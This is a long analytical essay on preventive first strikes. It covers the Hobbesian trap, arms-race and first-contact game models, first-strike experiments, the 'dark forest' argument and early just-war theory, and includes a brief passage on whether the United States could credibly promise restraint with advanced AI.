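In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it became able to. They find this difficult if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Making sacrifices to show goodwill would not help, because a United States that planned to dominate its rivals would have even more to gain from avoiding an attack now, and would make the same sacrifices to look peaceful. A public promise would work only if the penalty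 for breaking it outweighed the gains from domination, and a dominant state might care little about its reputation. Even a sincere promise might not last, because new leaders may not keep it and power can change the leaders who made it.

Patell and Guest also consider stronger guarantees. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The United States could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. But a dominant United States might be able to take the chips back by force, and rivals would have to be sure it had no other weapons hidden. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today.

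Reassuring the rival is easier if it is unsure about the danger, which Patell and Guest consider more realistic. The rival would face domination only if a decisive advantage is possible, the United States gets it, and the United States then uses it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival thinks each of these is 50% likely given the ones before, it would put the chance of domination at 12.5%. Modest reassurance that lowered the third probability to 20% would reduce the total to 5%. The reassurance might not have to be permanent, because the rival may expect to catch up. But it could backfire, because announcing limits on AI-derived weapons might convince rivals that such weapons were coming.

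## When both sides fear a first strike

So far, p has mostly stood for the chance that B is hostile. But a peaceful crew might also shell the settlement if it feared that the settlers would burn its ship. Thomas Hobbes described this motive in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), in a passage that the economists Baliga and Sjöström quote in *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011). He named three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people attack for gain; glory, for reputation; and diffidence, which then meant distrust, for safety. Hobbes thought that someone who distrusts his neighbours has no more reasonable protection than "anticipation", which means overpowering them before they can endanger him.

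*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) also quotes Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who made a similar observation in the next century. He wrote that everyone would be better off at peace, but since nobody can be sure of it, each attacks when it suits him, to forestall a neighbour who would do the same. He called many offensive wars "unjust precautions" for protecting the attacker's own possessions.

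In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling analysed what he called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In his example, as retold by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) in *Arms Races and Conflict*, a homeowner confronts a burglar and both have guns. Both might prefer that the burglar simply leave, but each is tempted to shoot first because the other may shoot out of fear. This is a Hobbesian trap, in which parties that would rather have peace attack because each fears that the other will attack first.

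### Fear and temptation

The Hobbesian trap is easy to confuse with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Two gangs are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would profit from raiding the other's warehouse even if it knew the other gang was staying home. Both end up worse off than if neither had raided, but knowing more about each other would not stop them.

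In a Hobbesian trap, each side would leave the other alone if it were confident that the other would do the same. Jervis compared this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate. Each hunter prefers the stag to the hare he could catch alone, and goes after the hare only if he doubts that the others will stay at their posts. Reassurance can therefore prevent an attack in a Hobbesian trap, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

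A large advantage from striking first can turn the trap into a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis thought war broke out in 1914 partly because each continental power believed that striking first would bring a major military advantage, so that even a country that preferred peace felt great pressure to attack. Baliga and Sjöström point out that if the advantage is large enough, a country will want to strike even when it expects its rival to wait. The rival then has to deter that country, because reassurance would achieve nothing.

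### How fear spreads

Suppose A and B must each decide tonight whether to strike, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's losses, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | 100 |
| A strikes | c | 50 |

The loss c includes the expense of the strike and A's reluctance to kill people who meant it no harm. When both strike, each loses 50, as if each had an even chance of striking first.

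If q is the chance that B strikes, A's expected loss is 100q from waiting and 50q + c(1 − q) from striking. Striking is better when

c < 50q/(1 − q)

The right-hand side is about 0.5 when q is 1%, 5.6 when q is 10%, and 50 when q is 50%. A party that hardly minds striking will do so even if it thinks an attack is unlikely, while a more reluctant one needs to be fairly sure that an attack is coming.

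Now suppose that 1% of parties are hostile and strike regardless of what they expect. The other 99% are peaceful, but their values of c are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and no party knows another's value. Since q is at least 1%, peaceful parties with c below about 0.5 will strike, and they make up 5% of all parties. Everyone can work this out, so everyone knows that q is at least 6%. At 6%, peaceful parties with c below about 3.2 will strike, which raises q to about 33%. At 33%, any party with c below about 24 will strike, which includes every peaceful party.

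Every party now loses 50, although 99% of them would have kept the peace if they had trusted the others to do the same. Making hostile parties rarer only adds steps to the reasoning. If one party in 10,000 is hostile, everyone is afraid after six steps instead of three. Peace is possible in this example only if everyone is certain that no party is hostile, and according to premise 2, A can never be certain of that.

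The result is very different if c ranges evenly from 0 to 100. The 1% who are hostile now frighten only about 0.5% into striking, those frighten about another 0.25%, and so on, until the share striking levels off at about 2%. A few hostile parties alone therefore do not destroy the peace, though a rumour that more than half of all parties were about to strike would set off the others.

The number of peaceful parties with a very low c matters most. In the example where everyone strikes, suppose c had ranged from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 10. Nobody except the hostile parties would then have had to strike, because a 1% chance of attack frightens only parties with c below about 0.5 into striking. Fear spreads only if some peaceful parties are almost willing to strike even when they aren't afraid.

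Baliga and Sjöström proved a general version of this result for two governments that decide whether to build new weapons. A government that stays unarmed while the other arms loses d. Arming costs it c, whatever the other does, and arming alone brings a small gain μ. Governments with c below μ always arm. If F(c) is the share of governments with a cost of c or less, then fear spreads until everyone arms, however rare the governments that always arm, if

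F(c)d ≥ c for every possible c

With d at 100, this means that at least 20% of governments must have costs of 20 or less, at least 50% must have costs of 50 or less, and similarly for every other cost. Suppose only 10% had costs of 20 or less. Even if all of them armed, a government with a cost of 20 would expect to lose only 10 by staying unarmed. It would prefer that to arming at a cost of 20, so arming out of fear could stop spreading at that point, provided the gain from arming alone was small enough.

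The arms race model assumes that arming always costs less than being caught unarmed, so evenly spread costs always lead to an arms race. In the island example, strikes stop at 2% because half of the peaceful parties would lose more than 50 by striking someone who waits, but would save only 50 by striking an attacker. Someone who thinks most people would find it terrible to kill peaceful strangers should therefore expect fear to spread less than the model predicts.

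The doubt also has to be mutual. Baliga and Sjöström note that fear cannot spread this way if everyone knows one government's preferences. If B knew that the settlers would hate to kill a peaceful crew, a peaceful B would have little reason to fear them, and the settlers would need to worry only about the rare hostile crew.

### Guessing what the other side is thinking

In the example, each party has to think about what the others think, and doing this well can also prevent a strike. *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates two civilizations that cannot communicate. One is stronger but might soon fall behind. An attack by the stronger one always succeeds, and a civilization loses one point if the other destroys it.

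In Kuusela and Roy's model, the stronger civilization always attacked when attacking carried no penalty. They then added a penalty of 0.1, mainly to represent moral reluctance. A stronger civilization that assumed its rival acted at random still attacked, and did so more often the surer it was that the rival would overtake it. But a stronger civilization never attacked if it treated its rival as rational and knew that the rival also disliked attacking. It could infer that the rival, once ahead, would gain nothing by destroying a weaker civilization that no longer threatened it.

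Attacks returned when each civilization thought there was a 50% chance that the other would lose nothing by attacking; without this doubt, there had been none. The stronger civilization attacked in up to about 23% of cases when it was fairly sure that its rival would overtake it. The margin of error was almost 25 percentage points, so the true rate could be much lower. The weaker civilization, which had hardly ever hidden before, now hid in roughly 30 to 50% of cases.

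The study's title presents higher-order reasoning as partly to blame, but such reasoning had kept the peace until doubt about intentions was introduced. A 50% chance that a rival would kill without reluctance is also far more than a mere possibility. Anyone who believes the chance is that high already has a grim view of the rival, and the settlers have no evidence for such a view of the crew.

### Talk and costly signals

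The two sides may not be able to escape the trap by telling each other they are peaceful, because a hostile government would make the same claim. Every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself. Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can still help if governments differ in how reluctant they are to arm.

In their solution, most governments are reluctant to arm, call themselves doves, and mean it. A few very tough ones also call themselves doves but always arm. Those in between mostly want to match the other side, and they call themselves hawks. When both governments call themselves hawks, both stay unarmed, because each has revealed that it is not one of those that always arm. When one calls itself a hawk and the other a dove, both arm. When both call themselves doves, the sincere ones stay unarmed.

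This works because the moderately tough governments have separated themselves from the doves, so a sincere dove has fewer of them to fear among the governments that claim to be doves. Fear then no longer spreads from one kind of government to the next. If governments that always arm are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

A government that sincerely wants peace will occasionally trust one that does not. In 1935, Britain signed an agreement that limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of its own. The British knew that Hitler's strength was hard to judge, but they thought trusting him was worth the risk. He did not intend to keep the agreement. By contrast, Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963.

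Talk does not help at all if the danger comes from false alarms, which Schelling also considered, because even a sincere promise not to attack does not change what a warning system shows. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw five American missiles on his early-warning system and decided they were not real. According to Abbink and colleagues, he later said his decision was based on "a guess".

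The settlers cannot talk to the crew, but they could try to reassure the crew through their actions. Jervis argued in 1978 that much depends on whether one side can tell the other's defences from its preparations for attack. A wall around the settlement would protect the settlers without endangering the ship, whereas a stack of pitch and torches on the beach would alarm the crew even if the settlers meant only to light the shore. Baliga and Sjöström say the distinction is often slight in practice. Even a wall might worry the crew, because it would give the settlers a safer place to retreat to after an attack.

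The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how costly signals can build trust. A costly signal is an act that a peaceful party is willing to perform but a hostile party would usually find too great a sacrifice. Suppose the crew left most of their gunpowder on the beach. If 90% of peaceful crews would do this but only 10% of hostile ones, the probability that the crew were hostile would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. With less gunpowder, the crew would also be less able to shell the settlement out of fear, so the gesture would reassure the settlers even if the crew were nervous.

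A signal like this works only if a hostile crew would rather risk a strike than send it. Patell and Guest doubted that American gestures of restraint over AI would always meet this condition. A peaceful crew also takes a risk by sending the signal, because the settlers might wait until the powder is ashore to attack. Smaller gestures are less risky but easier to fake. The two sides might therefore need several exchanges to build trust, and the settlers have only tonight.

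Gestures can also be misread. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes mistrust of an adversary from misperception (seeing its actions imperfectly) and misunderstanding (not knowing what the adversary has perceived or how much it trusts you). In an example about ancient Greece, Sparta sees an Athenian naval build-up as aggressive, while Athens sees it as affirming the status quo and believes Sparta agrees. If the crew fired a salute and the settlers mistook it for an attack, the crew might not realize they needed to explain it.

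The parties can escape the trap without trusting each other if neither gains by striking first. During the Cold War, both superpowers put nuclear missiles on submarines, which an attacker could not find and destroy in time to prevent retaliation. If B can always hit back with full force, A loses 100 if it strikes, whatever B does, but if it waits, it loses 100 only if B strikes. A therefore gains nothing by striking first, however much it fears B. The arrangement is expensive and leaves both sides exposed to accidents, but it protects a peaceful party from attacks motivated by fear as well as by malice.

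### First strikes in the laboratory

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people attack out of fear when nobody has anything to gain. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) paired strangers and gave each person 1,500 yen. During the next 60 seconds, either could press a button on a screen. The first to press it lost 100 yen, while the other lost 1,000 and could not strike back. If neither pressed it, both kept all their money.

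About half of the participants pressed the button. In another version, only one of the two had a working button, so that person had nothing to fear. One participant in 26 pressed it. This is good evidence that fear caused most of the attacks, because someone who wanted to hurt a stranger or come out ahead could have pressed the button in either version.

In her thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic says that participants had no reason to expect the other person to want to attack. That is true if only the money at stake is considered. But a participant with an even chance of being faster would lose less on average by pressing the button to attack if the other person was more than about 18% likely to press it. Since about half of the participants did press it, their fear of an attack was justified, although the only reason to expect one was that the other person might also be afraid.

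A later experiment, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), repeated the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University and lower stakes. Each student started with 1,000 yen, then worth about nine dollars, and stood to lose 500. The instructions avoided words such as "attack" and "opponent". This time, only 19.3% pressed the button. Even a student who was certain of being faster could expect to gain by pressing it only if the chance of an attack was above 20%, so those who pressed it out of fear overestimated the danger at least slightly.

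In a questionnaire, the students also rated how much they had worried that the other person would press first. On a seven-point scale, those who attacked averaged 5.47 and those who did not averaged 3.72. Half of the 34 attackers said they would have been happier if both had held back, and only five preferred a successful attack. The other 12 were indifferent, so their motives are less clear. People may also exaggerate their fear afterwards to excuse what they did, so the version with one working button is more convincing than the questionnaire.

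Both experiments also tested whether people were more likely to attack outsiders. The experimenters divided participants into groups on trivial grounds, such as whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. In the 2013 study, 32% attacked members of the other group and 29% attacked members of their own, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the later study, the rate was 19.3% for both. Some people will evidently strike first even against members of their own group who are not their enemies, though groups with a real history of conflict might behave differently.

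Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, made the attack more like elimination. Two players built up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost all past earnings and most future ones and could never retaliate, while the attacker gained no money. Abbink and de Haan found no "pure nastiness" but a strong fear of it, and the later paper by Abbink and colleagues reports that this fear led up to 80% of players to strike. Mutual trust could greatly reduce the hostility. More time together may therefore calm people or give them more chances to panic, depending on whether trust develops.

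In that later paper, players could also buy "rockets" for one Australian dollar each, and only a player with more rockets than the other could strike safely. If they had equal numbers, a strike destroyed them both. Attacks became much more common when one player began with a head start that the other could not make up. They became much rarer when the players could not see each other's rockets, because an attacker could not be sure of having more. Trade also made attacks less likely. The settlers and the crew are not equally powerful and do not trade, so neither of those restraints applies to them. But the settlers don't know how many men are on watch, and that might hold them back.

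In *Preventive Wars* (2022), Abbink, Dong and Huang tested the problem of rising powers that Fearon and Powell described. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising side could bind itself to a promise, and when the two sides could communicate or meet repeatedly.

Fear does not always lead to attacks. In other experiments with the button game, raising the risk of an attack led to more first strikes, partly because it reduced people's hope. In *Preemptive Strikes or not*, Song (2023) adapted the game for groups and found that members felt both intense fear and intense hope when facing a potential threat, but the threat did not make them attack more in the simplest version. They did tend to attack in versions with leaders or punishment, which made the groups more like real ones.

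It is hard to predict from these games how often people would strike when lives were at stake. Reluctance to kill should make real strikes rarer, since a student who wrongly presses the button only costs a stranger the price of a few lunches, while the settlers would burn forty people to death. But people also have far more to lose in a real attack, and larger possible losses seem to make them more likely to strike. The strike rate fell from about half to 19.3% when the possible loss was halved, though those figures come from separate studies and something else may explain the difference. The students were also alone at a screen and could not post lookouts, ask advice or retreat, as governments usually can.

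### Fear of a party that strikes on possibility

The Hobbesian trap provides a better argument for premise 5 than any considered so far. A does not need evidence that B is hostile, since a peaceful B might attack out of fear. When c ranges from 0 to 10, a 1% share of hostile parties is enough to make an attack certain, and A should then strike because it would lose 50 instead of 100.

But this argument works only if the crew fears the settlers, which means knowing that they could burn the ship and suspecting that they might try. A crew that goes to sleep in shallow water, within reach of six people with torches, does not seem to suspect this. The argument also depends on how reluctant peaceful parties are to strike. When c ranges from 0 to 100, the chance of an attack rises only from 1% to 2%, well below the strike thresholds of 7% and 17%.

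Premise 5 also makes the trap worse for everyone, including those who accept it. If A accepts the premise, it will strike however low it thinks the chance of attack is, so B cannot reassure it. Even if A wants only to be safe, its neighbours have as much to fear from it as from a hostile party.

Suppose c ranges from 0 to 100, so that about 2% of parties would strike if no peaceful party adopted premise 5. If 5% of the peaceful parties adopt it, the share that strikes rises to about 13%, because others begin to fear them. If 10% adopt it, the share rises to about 30%. Once hostile parties and followers of premise 5 together make up more than one party in nine, everyone comes to fear a strike. A peaceful party can then expect to lose at least 50 whatever it does, whereas before it could expect to lose about 2 by waiting.

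The effect is even stronger if B knows which rule A follows. B can then be sure that A will strike, and should strike first even if it would hate to, because it would lose 50 by striking first and 100 by waiting. If c is 10, B should strike even without being sure, as long as it thinks the chance that A is about to strike is greater than one in six.

A could try to keep its rule secret, but a government would find this difficult because it has to explain its policy to its own soldiers and voters. In 2002, the United States published its strategy of striking first. Secrecy also fails if B works out the five premises for itself and assumes that A has done the same.

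The defender might answer that the crew are asleep, so they cannot strike first tonight whatever they believe about the settlers, and they never will if the settlers' strike succeeds. That removes the danger from this crew, but the settlers adopted their rule before this ship arrived and will still have it when the next one does. If the rule let them strike only on evidence of hostility, peaceful crews would have much less to fear, and the settlers could still defend themselves against an attack. In the example, hostile parties strike whichever rule A follows, so A's choice affects only what the peaceful ones do.

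## The dark forest and parties not yet observed

The settlers could still get lucky if an interpreter turned up or the crew rowed ashore with gifts. Liu Cixin's science fiction novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) sets the problem among civilizations separated by light years, where A can expect no such luck. Its characters conclude that each civilization should destroy any other it finds.

### From two axioms to a first strike

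In the novel, the sociologist Luo Ji starts from the axioms that survival is the primary need of a civilization, and that civilizations keep growing while the total amount of matter in the universe stays the same. These axioms imply only that civilizations will eventually compete, so he also relies on two further ideas.

The dark forest argument rests partly on a chain of suspicion. Civilization A cannot tell whether civilization B is benevolent. Even if B is, B cannot tell whether A is, and A cannot tell what B has concluded about A. Neighbours on Earth can settle such doubts by talking, but a message between stars may take centuries. According to Mind Matters (2021), drawing on an account in Universe Today, even a benevolent civilization might therefore attack before finding out whether the other is hostile.

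The other is the technological explosion, the possibility that a civilization will advance enormously in less time than a message takes to arrive. A cannot dismiss B as primitive, because the light A sees left B long ago. B may overtake A if A does nothing, but making contact would give away A's position. Luo Ji compares the universe to a dark forest full of armed hunters, where a hunter who finds anyone else can only "open fire and eliminate them".

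This is the five-premise argument without the incidental details of the island case. Distance prevents A from learning B's intentions, the technological explosion ends A's opportunity to act, and the first axiom makes survival outweigh everything else. Premise 1 is also plausible here. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates that one tonne of spacecraft at half the speed of light would strike with the energy of 3.33 billion tonnes of TNT, about half that of all the world's nuclear weapons. A commenter in the forum discussion *dark forest theories* points out that an earlier novel, *The Killing Star* by Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski, used such weapons to argue for striking first.

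### What the axioms leave out

Changkun Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* (2026) reconstructs Liu's argument mathematically and finds that the two axioms do not imply its conclusion. Two civilizations could put survival first, share a finite universe, and still live in peace. This could happen if they could verify each other's intentions, if some authority enforced their agreements, if strikes rarely succeeded, or if they dealt with each other so often that neither would give up years of cooperation for one successful attack.

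Ou therefore adds five conditions: no authority can enforce agreements, no signal reveals intentions, messages travel no faster than light, a civilization's technology may advance very rapidly, and striking first can improve a civilization's chance of survival. The model does not use the axiom about finite matter, so the attacks Ou derives result from fear alone.

Ou treats the technological explosion as a probability. Suppose there is a 1% chance that B is hostile now, and a 20% chance that a peaceful B will become a lethal threat before A can check on it. Ou combines these into a threat of 20.8%, and uses that figure as the chance that B will strike regardless of what A does. As Ou acknowledges, this assumes that a civilization able to destroy another also becomes willing to. Without that assumption, the figure goes back to 1%, so nearly all of the estimated threat comes from treating B's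 capability as intent.

The chain of suspicion is weaker than it looks. One plausible-sounding version starts with a 1% chance that B is hostile. A peaceful B sees the same 1% chance that A is hostile, so A supposes that a peaceful B has a 1% chance of attacking out of fear, which raises the total chance of attack to 1.99%. Repeating the step raises it to 2.97%. After 68 steps it passes 50%, and with further steps it approaches 100%.

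If no peaceful civilization would strike at a danger below 7%, a 1% danger leads none of them to strike, and the danger stays at 1%. An earlier version of Ou's article wrongly assumed that a 1% danger would lead 1% of peaceful civilizations to strike. Ou corrected this in September 2026, and the correction is consistent with Baliga and Sjöström's result for arms races.

Ou also works out when striking is better than waiting. Suppose each side's strike fails with probability f, and a target that survives strikes back with the same chance of failure. If c is what the strike costs A, L is the loss of A's whole civilization, and p is the chance that B will strike, A does better by striking when

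p > f + c/((1 − f)L)

With f at 5%, c at 2 and L at 100, A needs p to exceed about 7.1%. As L grows, the required probability falls towards 5% but never below it, just as the strike threshold did on the island. Liu's first axiom therefore does not make a mere possibility enough.

Part of the model still supports the defender. When the threat is below the threshold, it is stable for every peaceful civilization to wait, and also stable for all of them to strike. Everyone does better if they all wait, but striking may be safer for a party that has no idea what the other will do. Game theorists call an action risk-dominant if it is the better choice when the other side is equally likely to take either action. When L is very large and 10% of civilizations are hostile, striking is risk-dominant if it succeeds more than 45% of the time. Ou also proves that players who see the payoffs slightly imperfectly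 will settle on the risk-dominant action.

That proof applies to two civilizations that have located each other, which would rarely happen. In Ou's first simulation, 10% of a hundred civilizations were hostile and strikes succeeded 70% of the time, so striking was risk-dominant. Yet among the non-hostile civilizations, striking fell to at most 2% in every run. Most of the civilizations they struck had never found them, so these strikes removed few real threats, while failed strikes and exposure to onlookers kept getting the strikers destroyed.

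Ou's second simulation is more favourable to Liu. Civilizations grew at different rates and reasoned about whether to strike. The peaceful ones struck 68% of those they found that were at most a fifth their size, but only 1% of their equals. Their overall strike rate was about the same even when no civilization was hostile. However, they lost only 0.05% as much by striking as they would by being destroyed. When Ou raised this to 5%, the strikes almost stopped. Giving a victim's destruction a twentieth of the weight of one's own would have roughly the same effect, so a little moral reluctance would be enough to protect weaker civilizations.

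The case for hiding requires much weaker assumptions. If some civilizations are hostile and broadcasting makes A easier to find, A has a reason to stay quiet, whether or not strikes usually work. Similarly, the blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, accepts that a civilization might sensibly hide from a genocidal one, but denies that this makes it rational to become genocidal itself. On the island, hiding would mean putting out the fires, which would harm nobody on the ship.

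### First contact as a game for two

Liu's civilizations cannot verify what they tell each other. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that two civilizations may not even be able to understand each other. They draw on a theory in the philosophy of language that words get their meaning from how people use them in context. A traveller can learn an unknown language by watching what its speakers do when they talk, but someone who receives only signals from a distant star cannot watch the senders, and exchanging more signals would not help.

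*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) then turns to game theory. It starts with a game between the United States and the Soviet Union in which war is risk-dominant, and extends it informally to humanity and an alien civilization. It argues that the lack of communication could lead both sides into a Hobbesian trap. With the figures from the earlier island example of that trap, if B is as likely to attack as to wait, striking is better for any party that would lose less than 50 by striking a B that waits.

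Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated danger to humanity's existence, and that even spreading the location of another civilization would be dangerous. They are more careful about violence, and Dam quotes them as saying that it "might be premature" to conclude that we ought to strike first.

The caution is justified because risk dominance depends on an even chance that B will attack, and being unable to talk to B doesn't make an attack 50% likely.

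### Whether the strike would work

Korhonen compares a civilization (A) that has just detected another (B) with the United States before the first Soviet nuclear test. Korhonen argues that destroying B makes A no safer if B can never harm A, and that if B can harm A, it may be able to retaliate.

A defender of Liu would answer that A should strike while B is still harmless. But distance makes this difficult. By Korhonen's estimate, a million civilizations spread evenly through the galaxy would be about 200 light years apart. A would see B as it was 200 years ago, and its weapon would take at least another 200 years to arrive. In that time B might spread to other planets or stars. The defender's argument requires B to develop fast enough to become a danger, yet slowly enough to remain an easy target for four centuries. The technological explosion makes such slow development much harder to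 believe.

A strike must also leave no survivors who could take revenge. Five thousand survivors, growing in number by 1% a year, could become seven billion in about 1,400 years (Korhonen says little more than 700). Even 1,400 years is a short reprieve for a civilization that attacked to secure its distant future. A's target might also be a decoy. A powerful civilization that worried about its neighbours could imitate a weak one to see who attacked it.

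To escape punishment, A has to identify the right targets, hit them, destroy B's ability to retaliate, and avoid a response from any third party. If A is 95% sure of each, the chance that at least one of these fails is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. At 90% each, it is about 34%. Korhonen thinks such risks would make an attacker hesitate, since the prospect of losing ten cities seems enough to deter the United States or Russia.

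The percentages are only illustrations, and the formula assumes that every failure brings punishment. The comparison with nuclear powers is also weaker than it seems, because a civilization that feared extinction might accept the loss of ten cities. If retaliation would destroy all of A, an 18.5% risk of it means that A should strike only if it thinks B is more than 18.5% likely to destroy it. If retaliation would kill only a tenth of A's people, that threshold falls to about 1.9%. Both thresholds leave out the resources used in the strike and B's losses.

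Korhonen also counts what A would lose by destroying a possible partner. Even very unequal civilizations could gain from trade if each concentrated on what it did relatively best. The defender can reply that, in Ou's model, no gain from trade can outweigh a risk of extinction. But B might also help A survive, for example by warning it of another danger, and a civilization that puts survival first would have to count that.

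Smith's main objection is that the forest is not dark. Space is mostly transparent, and advanced civilizations could search it with probes or enormous telescopes. If the most powerful ones destroyed everything they saw, they should have found and destroyed humanity already. If they are all hiding instead, Smith asks who is left to destroy the others.

Liu's defenders in *dark forest theories* reply that we see nobody because only the civilizations that hid have survived. Humans have been sending radio signals for about a century, so our survival suggests only that nobody within 50 light years both can detect weak signals and wants to kill whoever sent them. Another commenter objects that a killer with good telescopes would not wait for radio, since it could see signs of life long before humans evolved. This seems a fair answer to the point about radio, though we would not be here to discuss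 it if anyone had struck Earth early.

The forum's critics add that hiding limits a civilization's growth, because using much energy or matter makes it visible. A civilization that expanded instead could fill thousands of star systems in a few thousand years and become too strong for the hiders to stop. A defender replies that civilizations can expand quietly. Nobody has observed an alien civilization, so neither side can test its account of how they behave.

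### Parties that A has not found

Others besides B may observe A's strike and respond to it. Korhonen calls them "Nth civilizations" and suggests that they may well include B's own colonies, or even A's. A cannot estimate the strength of a witness it has never detected. A witness might fear a civilization that has just exterminated a stranger, and decide to attack it first. Dam quotes a similar warning from a 2015 paper by Chao Yu, who argued that a hunter who shoots a child may bring better hunters looking for him. Yu thought it safest for a civilization that discovers another to leave it alone and reduce contact with the outside.

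Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the possibility of unseen parties. If humanity found a civilization nearby, that would suggest there are many more. If the galaxy had only two civilizations, they probably wouldn't be neighbours, but if it had about a million, we would expect a neighbour about 200 light years away. If there are that many and nobody has attacked us, something may be preventing attacks. If both sides reasoned this way, each would think an attack unlikely, and they could avoid the Hobbesian trap.

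The inference from one civilization to many is fairly convincing, but the further inference that we are safe is weaker, because we may have been protected only by going unnoticed. Contact could end that protection, and a civilization that had already been attacked would not be around to observe that it was safe.

Dam asks how much the unseen parties could matter if A knows nothing about them. Dam found that ten of sixteen earlier treatments of whether to strike assume A knows everyone who could act. The sixteen are not a systematic sample, but the five-premise argument also assumes this.

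Dam's model has a first time step followed by n later ones. A cares only about surviving, so it compares its options by the expected number of steps it reaches. It can strike B, cooperate with B, or do neither, and it keeps to its choice. The chance that A survives a step in which nobody attacks it is a, which is below 1 because A might perish for some other reason. The margin, m, is how many more steps A can expect to reach with the better of two options than with the other if no unseen party acts.

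Suppose an unseen party does act, by attacking A, striking B or helping A. Its action may depend on what A chose. In the island example, a second ship behind the headland might be about to sink the first one anyway. Its captain will protect the settlement if the settlers have left the first ship alone, and destroy it if they have burned that ship. Striking might have seemed better by m, but the captain's response makes it much worse.

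Dam works out how much worse it could be. Whatever A chooses, it is there at the start of the first step and has a chance a of being there at the start of the next, because nobody attacks A in the first step. That leaves n − 1 steps, and A's chance of being there for each of them is at most a. The unseen party can therefore put the better option behind by almost a(n − 1), but no more. If u is the chance that an unseen party acts, the option keeps its lead under every belief about what that party would do only if

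u ≤ m/(m + a(n − 1))

In Dam's main example, A knows that B is an aggressor that will attack in every later step. Each of B's attacks has a 99% chance of destroying A, each strike by A has a 90% chance of destroying B, and a is 0.9. Over two later steps, A can expect 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it neither strikes nor cooperates. The margin is 0.722 and a(n − 1) is 0.9, so the limit on u is 0.722/1.622, or 0.445.

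| Later steps (n) | Margin from striking (m) | Most an unseen party could reverse it by, a(n − 1) | Limit on u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.722 | 0.9 | 0.445 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 |

If there is a 50% chance that someone else will act, A therefore cannot justify striking even a known aggressor without assuming something about what that other party would do. The only exception is when A knows that every other option would certainly destroy it.

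The last row depends heavily on possible help from an unseen party. Alone, A has a 10% chance of perishing in each step, so it cannot expect to last long even if it destroys B, but an unseen protector could in principle keep it alive for nearly all 200 steps. If A can rule out such help, the three limits become 0.471, 0.473 and 0.474, so they no longer fall as the period grows. If A could be sure that no unseen party was near enough to respond before the fifth later step, the limit over six steps would rise from 0.398 to 0.768, but A can never be sure that it has detected everyone nearby.

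When the chance of a witness is above 0.445, whether A should strike an aggressor depends on what A believes about the unseen party, so 0.445 isn't the point at which A should stop striking. If A has reason to think that the party would ignore its choice, striking may still be better even if the party is almost certain to act.

Dam recommends no option, and the result undermines confident restraint as much as confident attack. Suppose there is a 1% chance that B is an aggressor, and that otherwise B attacks only if A strikes it. If nobody else acts, A can expect 2.70 steps over the same period by leaving B alone and 2.63 by striking. Waiting is better, as it would be for any chance of aggression below 10%, which is the chance that a single strike by A fails. But the margin is only 0.072 steps, so waiting is sure to remain better only if the chance that an unseen party acts is at most 7.4%,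 and the settlers could hardly claim to know that it is.

Striking B might even protect A when there are unseen parties. In another of Dam's examples, B is no threat, but a strong enemy has one attack and will use it on A if A does nothing. If A strikes B, it reveals itself to a weak enemy, which attacks before the strong one but has only a 10% chance of success. The strong enemy then thinks A may already be gone and uses its attack elsewhere. Over seven steps, A's expected payoff is 4.87 if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

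This case is more contrived than Korhonen's case of a hostile witness. The strike helps A only because two enemies happen to have the right strengths and to attack in the right order. Korhonen's case requires only a witness that sees the strike and fears being next. The witness would also have a better reason to attack A than A had to attack B, because exterminating a peaceful stranger is evidence of hostility.

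## Whether a party that has done nothing may be killed

The calculations so far have counted the deaths of the forty people on the ship as a loss for A to weigh. But a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, even though one death is a smaller loss than five. The patient has a right not to be killed, and so do the crew, unless something has removed or overridden that right.

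McMahan, in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, describes four possible justifications for intentionally killing someone: the person deserves to die, has consented, is liable, or must die to prevent a much greater evil. The crew have not consented, and A knows of nothing they have done to deserve death. The remaining justifications are liability, which would mean that the crew, through their own conduct, had lost their right not to be killed, and preventing a much greater evil, which would override that right while they still had it.

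### Gentili and Grotius

Lawyers were arguing about this around 1600. Alberico Gentili, an Italian who taught law at Oxford, held in *De Iure Belli* (1598) that a state may go to war out of fear that another will attack it. He declined to say which fears justified war, and quoted Cicero's remark that everyone should be free to fear what he chooses. The closest he came to a rule was that states should oppose powerful and ambitious princes. He wrote that "it is enough to be able to do harm," which is close to premise 5.

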